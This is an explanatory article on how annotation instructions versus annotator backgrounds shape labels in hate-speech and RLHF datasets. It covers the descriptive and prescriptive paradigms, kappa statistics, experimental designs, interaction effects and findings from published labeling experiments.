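# Changing the Instructions, Keeping the Annotators: Descriptive and Prescriptive Labeling

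## Asking for personal judgment or for rule-following

In data labeling, people called annotators attach judgments to examples so that a machine learning system can learn from them. Some annotators mark social media posts as hateful or acceptable, while others choose the better of two chatbot answers. Whoever runs the project can ask annotators for their own opinions or give them written rules to apply regardless of what they think. Researchers have shown repeatedly that annotators with different backgrounds and beliefs label the same text differently. Testing how far those differences depend on the instructions requires changing the instructions while keeping the annotators comparable.

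An annotator shown the post "Journalists are vermin, every last one of them" might be asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" or "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Both wordings come from an experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with text).

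Many people would say they feel the post is hateful. Under Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, hateful conduct means a direct attack on people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religious affiliation, sexual orientation or serious disease. Occupation is not on the list, so an annotator who applies that definition should say the post doesn't meet the criteria, even if they find it thoroughly hateful. The definition also excludes attacks on "concepts or institutions", so it doesn't cover a post that ridicules a religion but not its followers. Conversely, a sneer at some nationality may fit the definition and still not bother an annotator who shares the dislike.

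The question annotators answer determines what a model trained on their labels predicts. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, discusses Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic comments. If three of ten annotators feel that a text is toxic, the service's developers train it to give that text a score of 0.3. The score in effect estimates what share of people like those annotators would find the text toxic. If the annotators had applied a rulebook instead, the score would estimate whether the text breaks the rules, though it might still be called "toxicity". Bhandari warns that a dataset of personal judgments cannot train a system meant to catch only explicit hate, because the annotators will have marked implicit hate as well.

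A label depends on several things besides the post, including the annotator pool and the instructions. The annotator pool is the set of people from whom a study or dataset draws its annotators. The instructions are everything the annotators learn about the task: the question, definitions, rules and examples. The guidelines, which are optional, are the written rules and definitions within the instructions. Latitude is how far the instructions leave the label to the annotator's own judgment. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses "discretion" in much the same sense and compares annotators to judges who must apply broad principles to cases that the principles do not settle.

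Instructions vary in how much they leave to the annotator's judgment. The personal question about the journalist post leaves nearly everything to the annotator. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, leave much less, but Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. Other questions call for neither the annotator's own opinion nor a rule. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives the example "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which has the annotator report on other people's views. Röttger and colleagues ruled out that reading of their personal question by telling annotators to disregard what other people might find hateful.

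### The descriptive and prescriptive paradigms

Röttger and colleagues describe two paradigms for collecting labels. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own judgment, and the dataset works like a very detailed survey of what they believe. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one belief, which the dataset's creators have written into the guidelines. The names follow usage in linguistics, where a descriptive account reports how people speak and a prescriptive one lays down how they should. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels that record whether a factual feature is present.)

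Röttger and colleagues think the choice of paradigm depends on what the data are for, and that neither is better in general. A researcher who studies how perceptions of hate vary needs descriptive labels. An engineer building a model to enforce a social media company's policy needs prescriptive ones, because annotators' personal opinions are a poor basis for such a model.

The paradigms differ most in how they treat disagreement. Suppose that twenty annotators label the journalist post and twelve call it hateful. In a descriptive dataset, the split is a finding in itself, because it shows that the post is contentious. Developers can train a model on the proportions, or model individual annotators and groups separately. Taking a majority vote would discard eight of the opinions the dataset was meant to collect. In a prescriptive dataset, the same split is, in Röttger and colleagues' phrase,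 "a call to action". Either some annotators misapplied the guidelines, or the guidelines don't cover insults to a profession and need a new rule.

Descriptive labels have no correct answer to check against, so a few of the eight dissenters may have misread the post, and nobody can easily tell. A dataset meant to represent a population also needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each post, and most datasets have only three to five. With prescriptive labels, the hard part is writing the guidelines. Someone must choose the belief to encode, possibly without consulting the people it affects, and no set of rules covers every post, so annotators sometimes fall back on their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues add that biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit, and cite earlier work in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels without eliminating it.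 But because prescriptive guidelines state the encoded belief in writing, outsiders can read it and object.

Röttger and colleagues mainly want to discourage datasets that follow neither paradigm. They write that dataset creators have mostly left subjectivity unaddressed, and that the result is an "undesirable middle ground" in which labels neither capture a range of beliefs in an interpretable way nor reflect one belief consistently. For example, annotators for one hate-speech dataset received eleven detailed criteria, but one of these was the use of a "problematic" hashtag, which they had to judge for themselves. Another team gave annotators a short definition that depended partly on the perceived intent of the person posting.

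Their own survey only partly supports this complaint. In an appendix, they rate eleven English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and find only those two not clearly aligned with either paradigm. They rate five as strongly aligned with one paradigm or the other and four as moderately aligned. "Most datasets" sit in the middle only if the moderate cases count, and the survey is selective. It does show that the latitude given to annotators varies a lot between datasets meant to measure roughly the same thing.

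The choice of paradigm also tends to affect who does the labeling. For descriptive labeling, Bhandari recommends a diverse annotator pool, or one that shares the identity of the people under attack; with a precise codebook, almost anyone can annotate. Röttger and colleagues report a shift toward annotators with relevant experience, since applying long guidelines takes training. Anyone comparing an existing descriptive dataset with an existing prescriptive one is therefore probably comparing different annotators as well as different instructions.

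### Percentage agreement and Fleiss' kappa

Most of the evidence on instructions includes a measure of agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which for two annotators is the share of posts they label the same way. With more than two, one can take the share of annotator pairs that match on each post and average it over the posts.

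Raw percentages flatter the annotators, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, because some matches come about by luck. Two people who answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if neither has read the posts. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For yes/no labels, $P_e = p_{yes}^2 + p_{no}^2$, where $p_{yes}$ and $p_{no}$ are the shares of "yes" and "no" among all the labels. This is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the full set match. The numerator is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative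 value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose three annotators say whether each of ten posts is hateful, and do this for two different sets of posts:

| Votes on a post | Matching pairs | Posts in set A | Posts in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes, 0 no | 3 of 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 yes, 2 no | 1 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 yes, 3 no | 3 of 3 | 4 | 8 |

Both sets have eight unanimous posts and two split ones, so observed agreement in each is (8 × 1 + 2 × ⅓) / 10, or about 87%. In set A, 15 of the 30 labels are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.867 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.73. In set B, only 2 of the 30 labels are "yes", so chance agreement rises to 0.876 and kappa falls to −0.07. The low figure makes sense, since no two annotators in set B agreed that the same post was hateful. But kappas are hard to compare between datasets with different proportions of hateful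 posts. New instructions can change how often people answer "yes" even on identical posts, which changes chance agreement, so it helps to report the plain percentage alongside kappa.

A common convention describes values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair" and from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". These cut-offs are based on little more than their inventors' opinion.

The meaning of a high or low kappa depends on the paradigm. Röttger and colleagues accept kappa as a useful, if noisy, measure of quality for prescriptive labels, but think that for descriptive labels it can at best show how subjective the task is. Coyne likewise considers agreement statistics inappropriate when annotators are meant to represent a population's diversity. A descriptive dataset with a kappa of 0.2 may still represent a divided public very well.

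A high kappa also doesn't prove that the labels are right. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with labeling experience. They stress that annotators can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way. In their account, problems with labels can come from annotators who ignore the instructions, unclear instructions, material that contains too little information, differences in personal values, or the wrong sort of annotator. You can't tell from a low kappa which of these is the cause, and a project manager who assumes that the annotators are at fault may refuse to pay people who read a vague rule in good faith.

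One partial remedy is to give the same annotator the same item again some time later, because a settled opinion should recur and a slip probably will not. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

### From comparisons to a preference model

Chatbot developers use annotators in a related way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a user's request with two or more possible answers and indicate which is better. If several annotators judge the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts, perhaps by majority. They then fit a preference model (also called a reward model), which scores any answer to a request. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that it tends to produce higher-scoring answers. Some newer methods skip the preference model and train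 the chatbot directly on the same kind of comparisons.

The usual way to fit the scores, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy sign of some underlying strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, each should win half the time. If A's score is one point higher, A should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The comparisons don't record why annotators chose an answer, so the scores reflect whatever consistently led them to prefer one kind of answer, whether a rule, a political conviction or a liking for long replies.

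Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, applied the descriptive and prescriptive paradigms to this kind of data. A developer can define "helpful" or "harmless" in detail or let annotators decide what the words mean. If annotators decide, they may be judging different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Their disagreement would then look like a clash of values, although a vague question caused it. Having them label the same item again would not expose the problem, because each annotator would interpret the word as they did before.

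Written principles do not necessarily settle the choice either. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One reply sends the user to a doctor and mentions a possible brain tumor, while another offers reassurance and advises rest. The guidelines might list accuracy, referring people to experts and avoiding anxiety as principles for a chatbot, but leave annotators to rank them. Annotators who accept all three could then still pick different replies because they rank them differently.

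If a preference model's values come mostly from the guidelines, a developer who dislikes the result can rewrite the guidelines, and critics know which document to read. If they come mostly from the annotators, choosing annotators is a decision about values, and new guidelines may change little. The source of the values also affects who is responsible for them. Coyne distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers, and whom the designers may freely overrule, from annotators who supply independent evidence or have some authority to decide on the public's behalf. He argues that a company that claims to defer to its annotators while steering them appears to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

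The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions alongside culture, expertise, fatigue and demographics among the things that make human judgments vary, but doesn't say how much each contributes. A finished dataset is often little help in working that out. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that in ordinary prescriptive labeling, annotators do not record which guideline they relied on for each item. If annotators chose answer A, the record will usually look the same whether a rule required it or they preferred it.

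## How an experiment separates instructions from annotators

An experiment can show how much rules and personal opinions each affect labels on average. When comparable annotators label the same posts under different instructions, the difference in their labels is the effect of the instructions. To make the annotators comparable, researchers can use the same people for each set of instructions or randomly assign people to different sets.

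### Three designs

The most literal way to keep the annotators is to have the same people label the posts twice, once under each set of instructions. The researcher can then see which annotators changed which labels. This design also needs fewer people, because differences in annotators' general strictness don't affect the comparison. In simulations in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025), an experiment with separate groups needed up to four times as many people to detect a small effect equally reliably.

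In return, the researcher must also assume that everyone completes both rounds, that nothing else changes their answers in between, and that the first instructions don't influence the second set of labels. The last assumption, no carry-over, is usually the hardest to meet. List illustrates carry-over with an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy, in which people judged a car salesman whose lie cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Among people who judged only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair. That fell to 18% among those who judged both, presumably because the smaller lie looked minor beside the $1,000 one.

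Carry-over is a concern in labeling too. An annotator who has just read that insults to a profession don't count is unlikely to forget this when next asked for their personal feelings. They may also guess the purpose of the study and exaggerate the difference, or repeat their old labels to look consistent. Researchers can have half the annotators start with each set of instructions, but List warns that this may not remove carry-over, particularly if it is stronger in one order than in the other. A long break between rounds lets memories fade, but also gives people time to drop out or change their minds. If carry-over seems to have affected the second round, researchers can still use the first-round labels to compare the two groups.

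Annotators also change their labels for reasons unrelated to the instructions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical antithesis in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labeled 80 items twice under the same instructions. One changed 19 labels and the other changed 13. Practice may add a systematic shift. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked how 25 annotators' labels changed between rounds. They point out that, without correct answers, a change in how often a label is used doesn't show whether the annotators have improved. A same-person study therefore needs some annotators who repeat the task under the same instructions.

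Random assignment avoids carry-over by giving each annotator only one set of instructions. In this design, a "fixed pool" means that all annotators come from the same source and have the same chance of receiving each version, so the groups should be alike on average even though the individuals differ. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to one of five arrangements of a hate-speech task, then checked that the five groups were demographically similar. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), Wessel, Spinde and colleagues randomly assigned 354 Americans to different definitions of media bias. They decided against showing each person more than one definition because annotators would have compared them.

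Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect of the instructions across the pool, but not which annotators were affected. If annotators flag half the posts under both instructions, the instructions may have made no difference to anyone, or they may have made some people stricter and others more lenient.

A crossed design partly separates these possibilities. The researcher records traits such as politics or gender and assigns annotators from each group to each set of instructions, as Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) did in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*. "Fixed pool" here means that every version of the instructions gets the same mix of groups. The researcher can then estimate the effect of the instructions within each group, the gap between groups under each set of instructions, and how much that gap changes with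 the instructions.

Researchers can't randomly assign annotators' politics, however, so a gap between liberals and conservatives may partly reflect age, education or other differences between the groups. But if researchers randomly assign the instructions within each group, they can attribute a *change* in the gap to the instructions.

### Average label, agreement and group gap

New instructions can change the average label, the agreement between annotators and the gap between groups, but a change in one doesn't reliably predict a change in the others. In Wessel and colleagues' experiment, longer definitions slightly raised agreement, from 0.35 to 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and can be used with rating scales. But the average rating showed no detectable change for three of the four kinds of bias.

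Agreement can be poor even when there is no gap between groups. If every annotator, liberal or conservative, flags a different half of the posts, annotators will often disagree, but a comparison of the two groups will find no difference in how much they flag. This may be common, since the results of *Who and What?* (2026) suggest that much label variation comes from individuals' reactions to particular items, which recorded traits don't capture well. In Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' experiment, the guideline with the smallest group differences also produced low agreement.

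A large gap in flag rates limits how much two groups can agree. If group A flags 60% of posts and group B flags 30%, a random member of A and a random member of B will disagree on at least 30% of posts on average. But the groups can still disagree widely when the gap is small. With flag rates of 45% and 40%, agreement between them could be as high as 95% if they flag nearly the same posts, or as low as 15% if they flag none of the same posts.

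### A two-by-two example

Suppose two equally large groups of annotators label the same posts. Chance assigns half of each group to an open question and half to detailed rules, and they flag the following shares of posts:

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points |
| Detailed rules | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 5 points |
| Change | −15 points | +10 points | −2.5 points | −25 points |

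The average hardly moves, because the rules make group A flag less and group B flag more. The gap falls from 30 points to 5. Statisticians call the change in the gap an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another:

$$(45 - 40) - (60 - 30) = -25$$

Comparing the instruction effects in the two groups gives the same figure, since −15 − 10 = −25.

A researcher with only part of this data could measure correctly and still generalize too far. Someone who collected only the first row would find a 30-point gap and might conclude that choosing annotators is the most important decision in building a dataset. Someone who collected only the second row would find a 5-point gap and might conclude that it hardly matters who does the labeling. Detailed rules would seem to make annotators more lenient in a study of group A alone, and stricter in a study of group B alone.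 A researcher who randomly assigned the instructions to annotators but didn't record their groups would see a drop of 2.5 points and probably report that instructions make little difference.

The average effect also depends on the mix of annotators. In a pool that is 80% group A, the rules would cut the flag rate from 54% to 44%. In a pool that is 80% group B, they would raise it from 36% to 41%, and with 40% from group A the average wouldn't change at all. Two careful experiments with the same instructions could therefore report effects in opposite directions simply because they recruited from different places. (These figures concern labels; what a preference model learns from them is a further step.)

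### The latitude hypothesis

The latitude hypothesis is that annotators' attitudes shape labels mainly when the instructions leave room for them. In the example, it predicts that the gap will shrink as the rules tighten, which is a negative interaction when subtracting as above. It makes no prediction about the average label.

Personality psychologists similarly distinguish "strong" situations, in which norms or conventions make nearly everyone behave alike, from "weak" ones, in which individual differences show (Schmitt, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2013, *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model*). *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* cites some evidence for this, a meta-analysis in which conscientiousness predicted job performance less well in tightly constrained occupations, such as operating nuclear equipment, than in loosely constrained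 ones, such as writing poetry. But people choose their occupations, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment with random assignment would give.

*Understanding the Relationship between Situational Strength and Burnout* lists four things that make a situation strong: clarity, consistency, constraints and consequences. Written guidelines mostly supply clarity and constraints. Annotators face few consequences for ignoring them if nobody checks their work, so the same guidelines might control labels at one company but not at another.

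A simple model makes the latitude hypothesis more precise. Let $r$ be the rule's verdict on a post, 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Let $a$ be the probability that an annotator would flag the post on their own judgment, and let $\lambda$ stand for latitude, from 0 (the rule decides everything) to 1 (the annotator does):

$$P(\text{flag}) = (1 - \lambda)\,r + \lambda\,a$$

Averaging over all the posts and over the members of each group gives the groups' flag rates. The rule contributes equally to both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

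$$\text{group gap} = \lambda\,(\bar a_A - \bar a_B)$$

Halving the latitude should therefore halve the gap, whether the rule is strict or lenient.

If we assume that the open question leaves everything to the annotators, then $\lambda = 1$ for that question, and their own rates are the 60% and 30% in the table. The 5-point gap under the rules then implies $\lambda = 5/30$, or one sixth. For group A, the model gives 45 = (5/6) × *R* + (1/6) × 60, where *R* is the percentage of posts that break the rule. So *R* = 42, and group B's figures give the same answer.

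The model has two unknowns, which can be chosen to match two numbers, so the fit isn't evidence for it. Evidence would have to come from testing further predictions. For instance, if the model is right, a third group that flags 50% of posts under the open question should flag about 43% under the rules, and experts who apply the rules strictly should find violations in about 42% of the posts.

The hypothesis could fail in several ways. The rules might lower both groups' rates by 10 points, to 50% and 20%. That would be a substantial instruction effect, but the gap would still be 30 points and the interaction would be zero. The groups might also read the rules differently. If a rule forbids "problematic" content, conservatives and liberals may each apply it faithfully to different posts. The rule's contribution would then no longer cancel out when the groups are compared, and detailed guidelines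 could even widen the gap. One group might also follow the rules more closely than the other.

An overall effect of attitudes does not test the hypothesis, because an average over several definitions can be near zero even if attitudes matter under some of them. Wessel and colleagues found that, after controlling for the definition, annotators' political orientation and attitudes to gender affected ratings by less than 0.10 points on a six-point scale. They also checked whether the effect of gender attitudes varied with the definition, and found that the variation was negligible. But their definitions changed what counts as bias and were not meant to vary how much annotators could decide for themselves. If the 0.10 is a regression coefficient, ratings could also differ by up to 0.7 points from one end of their eight-point political scale to the other.

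### When nearly everyone gives the same label

If 98% of annotators flag a post, very little variation is left for attitudes to explain. If the annotators are split into two equal groups, the largest possible gap between the groups on that post is 4 points, when 100% of one group and 96% of the other flag it. On a post that half the annotators flag, the gap could be as large as 100 points. Schmitt and colleagues compare strong situations to test questions so easy or so hard that they barely distinguish between people.

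A study that uses mostly flagrant abuse and harmless small talk will therefore find small gaps between groups of annotators under any instructions. Those small gaps do not show that the annotators share attitudes or that the guidelines brought them into agreement.

Gaps can also shrink because instructions push everyone toward the same end of the scale. Suppose the instructions are to flag anything that might conceivably offend someone, and group A's rate rises from 60% to 97% while group B's rises from 30% to 90%. The gap falls from 30 points to 7, but group A's odds of flagging (the chance of flagging divided by the chance of not flagging) are still about 3.5 times group B's. Measured by odds, attitudes matter as much as before, and the gap in points is smaller only because both rates are close to 100%. This distinction may not matter to someone who only wants consistent labels, but it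 should matter to a researcher testing whether annotators set their attitudes aside.

In the two-by-two example, the average rates stay near the middle while the odds ratio falls from 3.5 to about 1.2, so a general push toward or away from flagging does not explain this well. Flag rates for individual posts would help to test that explanation, because a rule that replaces personal judgment should raise the rate on some posts and lower it on others, whereas a general push toward flagging should raise it on nearly all of them.

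### Why two significance tests are not enough

Suppose a study finds a group gap of 12 points under an open question and 7 points under detailed rules, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 5 points. The 12-point gap is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, and the 7-point gap isn't, with a p-value of about 0.16. The change between them is only 5 points, and its standard error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7. The p-value for the change is about 0.48, so the study provides almost no evidence that the rules changed the gap, and it would be a mistake to report that they eliminated it.

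The statistician Andrew Gelman described this mistake in *the difference* (2005), after seeing a leading political scientist and a psychologist make it within a couple of weeks. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends comparing the two effects directly in one test, which here means testing the interaction.

The mistake is common. In *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021) examined 92 articles whose designs made it possible to test whether a treatment or other factor affected males and females differently. Only 27 explicitly tested for this difference. Of the 53 articles that reported a different effect in each sex, 24 relied on separate tests for males and females, and only 16 presented a significant interaction.

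Separate tests can also miss an interaction. In an example from *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?*, neither group difference is significant (p = 0.908 and p = 0.174), but a plot of the averages suggests that the difference changed. In labeling research, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested for group differences under each guideline separately and did not formally test whether those differences changed between guidelines.

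Testing an interaction takes many annotators. With four equally large cells, as in the two-by-two table, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average instruction effect, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many annotators.

A large number of labels can make results seem more certain than they are. If 200 annotators label 50 posts each, the study has 10,000 labels but only 200 random assignments of instructions. Makin and Orban de Xivry explain that researchers should count the units they can assign independently, which here are the annotators. Treating every label as independent makes chance differences look significant. Wessel and colleagues accounted for similarity among ratings of the same article, but not among the six ratings from each annotator. They argue that their design makes it hard to separate differences between annotators from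 the effects of definitions. Even so, the evidence for their smaller effects, such as the one for political bias, is weaker than the p-values suggest.

### What else changes with the instructions

A rulebook gives annotators less latitude than a one-line question. It is also longer, contains more examples and is harder to understand, and it may tire annotators or lead them to quit. Random assignment doesn't remove these differences, because they come with the instructions. If one of them shifts both groups by the same number of points, it cancels out of the interaction but still distorts the average.

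Wessel and colleagues tested the effect of length by writing a short and a long version of each definition. For bias in language, the average rating varied from 2.97 to 3.77 depending on the concept defined, but only from 3.24 to 3.50 between short and long versions. For gender, political and context bias, they found no clear effect of length. However, their long versions only added explanation and supporting examples, while real guidelines also cover exceptions and borderline cases. Röttger and colleagues used a separate control group to check for effects of guideline length in their hate-speech experiment.

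Examples need to be controlled separately from the rules, because an annotator may skim the rules and flag whatever resembles the examples. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) treats the number and choice of examples as important decisions in writing a tutorial. If one version of the instructions has ten examples and the other has none, the researcher can't tell whether the rules or the examples changed the labels. Wessel and colleagues kept the number of examples the same across competing concepts for this reason.

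Their annotators also rated all the definitions about equally clear, averaging close to 4 on a seven-point scale. But people can find a definition clear and still misread it, so a short quiz on invented cases would test comprehension better. Some annotators may also barely use the definitions. They reopened the definitions of language and context bias about 21% of the time, and those of gender and political bias only 6.5% of the time. An experiment like this measures the effect of *giving* people instructions, and following them may have a larger effect.

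Confusing instructions can also produce the result that the latitude hypothesis predicts. Suppose a rulebook is so confusing that annotators click at random five times out of six and otherwise use their own judgment. Group A would then flag about 52% of posts and group B about 47%. The gap would fall to 5 points, exactly as in the two-by-two example, because the equation is the same with random clicks in place of the rule. Agreement between annotators should rise if they are following a clear rule and drop to around 50% if most of them are guessing, so measuring it would distinguish the two cases.

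Fatigue can build up within a single session. Beck reports that annotators became slightly less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as they worked through a task, because of either tiredness or learning. Wessel and colleagues found that average reading time fell from 176 seconds for the first article to 103.5 seconds for the sixth, but ratings didn't drift. They couldn't rule out that some definitions were more tiring than others. Showing posts in random order keeps fatigue from affecting some posts more than others, but doesn't help if the longer instructions wear people out sooner.

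Dropout is more serious, because it can undo the random assignment. Suppose half of group A would flag 80% of posts under any instructions and the other half 40%, for an average of 60%. If half of the stricter annotators abandon the rulebook version, the average among those who remain falls to about 53%, even though nobody has changed a label. If group B stays at 30%, the gap between the groups shrinks from 30 points to about 23. Wessel and colleagues report that 84 people dropped out of their study and 354 completed it, but their main text doesn't break the dropouts down by definition. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recruited new annotators where others had left surveys unfinished, which kept the groups the same size but replaced people who had quit with people who were willing to finish.

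## Hate-speech experiments: personal judgment against written rules

Röttger and colleagues tried out their two paradigms in a small randomized experiment. They recruited 60 annotators in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, and randomly split them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful, in the same order. Only the instructions differed:

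- The personal-judgment group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful.
- The guidelines group said whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. Their prompt told them to disregard their own feelings and linked to detailed guidelines.
- The short-definition group answered the same question as the guidelines group but saw only a brief definition. A post was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one.

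| Group | Pairs that agree | Kappa | Chance agreement | "Hateful" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.67 | about 20% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.71 | about 17% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.68 | about 20% |

Röttger and colleagues published the agreement figures and kappas, and the last two columns follow from them by a calculation explained below.

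In the personal-judgment group, an average of 73% of annotator pairs agreed on a post, the rate that would result if three of the twenty annotators dissented on every post. With one dissenter, 90% of pairs agree, so the guidelines group must have been unanimous on at least 75 of the 200 posts to average 93.7%.

The posts were deliberately hard to label. They came from a 2017 collection of tweets by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, and Röttger's team wanted disagreement, so they took only posts on which the three original annotators had split two to one. The team points out that people can agree very well on clear-cut hate and non-hate even with minimal guidelines. The gain in agreement from 0.20 to 0.78 therefore shows how much detailed guidelines can help with contentious posts, and the gain on an ordinary mix would probably be smaller.

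Annotators could withdraw at any point, and Röttger and colleagues don't report how many in each group did. If the guidelines led careless annotators to withdraw, that would account for some of the improvement.

### What a short definition does and doesn't change

Annotators in the short-definition group agreed with each other slightly less than those in the personal-judgment group, which suggests that the detailed guidelines mattered. The first two groups alone couldn't show this, because people might share a rough idea of what officially counts as hate speech, and asking about "criteria" instead of feelings might be enough to bring it out. In that case, the short-definition group should have agreed more than the personal-judgment group. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little prescriptive instruction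 tend to fall back on their own views.

The comparison with the short-definition group doesn't show which feature of the guidelines raised agreement. The guidelines were both longer and more precise than the definition, so a long but vague document would have been a useful comparison. The control also has a small flaw, because only the guidelines group's prompt asked annotators to set their feelings aside. That one sentence is unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but a fourth group could have been used to test this.

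An earlier experiment also found that a short definition did little to improve agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 56 people to one of two online surveys about the same 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. 25 people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The rule prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of race, religion, disability and similar characteristics. The other 31 saw no definition and gave their own opinion.

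| | With definition | Without definition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Tweets that Twitter should ban | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness (1 to 6) | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and it wasn't consistently higher when people had the definition. Too few people took part to rule out that having the definition reduced how often they called tweets hate speech, but the share of tweets they wanted banned nearly doubled. People with the definition gave different answers to the hate-speech and ban questions only 18 times out of 500, while those without it evidently thought that many tweets they considered hate speech should stay up.

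Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. A less interesting explanation is that the definition was a list of things Twitter doesn't allow, so someone who had just decided that a tweet fit it had more or less answered whether Twitter should ban the tweet. Either way, the definition affected people's answers to a question on which they were free to give their own opinion.

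Ross and colleagues also calculated, for each tweet, the share of each group that called it hate speech. The two sets of shares correlated at 0.895, so the short definition did little to change which tweets people were most likely to call hate speech. The correlation could be this high even though individuals agreed so little, because averaging over 25 or 31 people smooths out individual differences.

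Familiarity with definitions of hate speech hadn't helped the research team much either. Before the experiment, six of them labeled the larger collection the tweets came from, with two people judging each tweet, and reached an alpha of only 0.38. The usual definitions don't clearly include or exclude some statements, such as their example "the refugees will live off our money", which is a generalization and perhaps unfair.

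### Agreement rose, but the average barely moved

Röttger and colleagues don't report how often each group chose "hateful", but one can estimate it by rearranging the formula for kappa to find the chance agreement:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

For the guidelines group, chance agreement is (0.937 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.71. With two labels, chance agreement is the sum of the squares of their shares, so the shares are about 17% and 83%. The same calculation gives about 20% and 80% for the other two groups.

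The shares here are estimates from the published agreement figures, which don't show which label was rarer. The table is based on the assumption that it was "hateful". If "non-hateful" was rarer in all three groups, the difference is still about three points. The conclusion would fail only if "hateful" was the rarer label in one group and the more common one in another, which is hard to believe for identical posts. The researchers' public repository, *annotation paradigms*, has a separate column of labels for each annotator, so a direct count would show which label was rarer.

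On these estimates, the guidelines lowered the share of "hateful" labels by about three percentage points and raised agreement by twenty. If they had only made annotators slightly less likely to choose "hateful", leaving kappa at 0.20, agreement would have risen to about 77%, not 94%. The guidelines' main effect was therefore to concentrate the "hateful" labels on the same posts, whereas annotators using their own judgment scattered them over many.

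The guidelines barely changed the averages, but they did change the labels on particular posts. That makes a large difference for anyone training a model, because the model learns from those labels.

### Telling annotators about a writer's dialect or race

Instructions can also change how annotators label one kind of text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among but not exclusive to African Americans. Some of its everyday words look offensive to outsiders. They trained a model on Davidson's collection, and it marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

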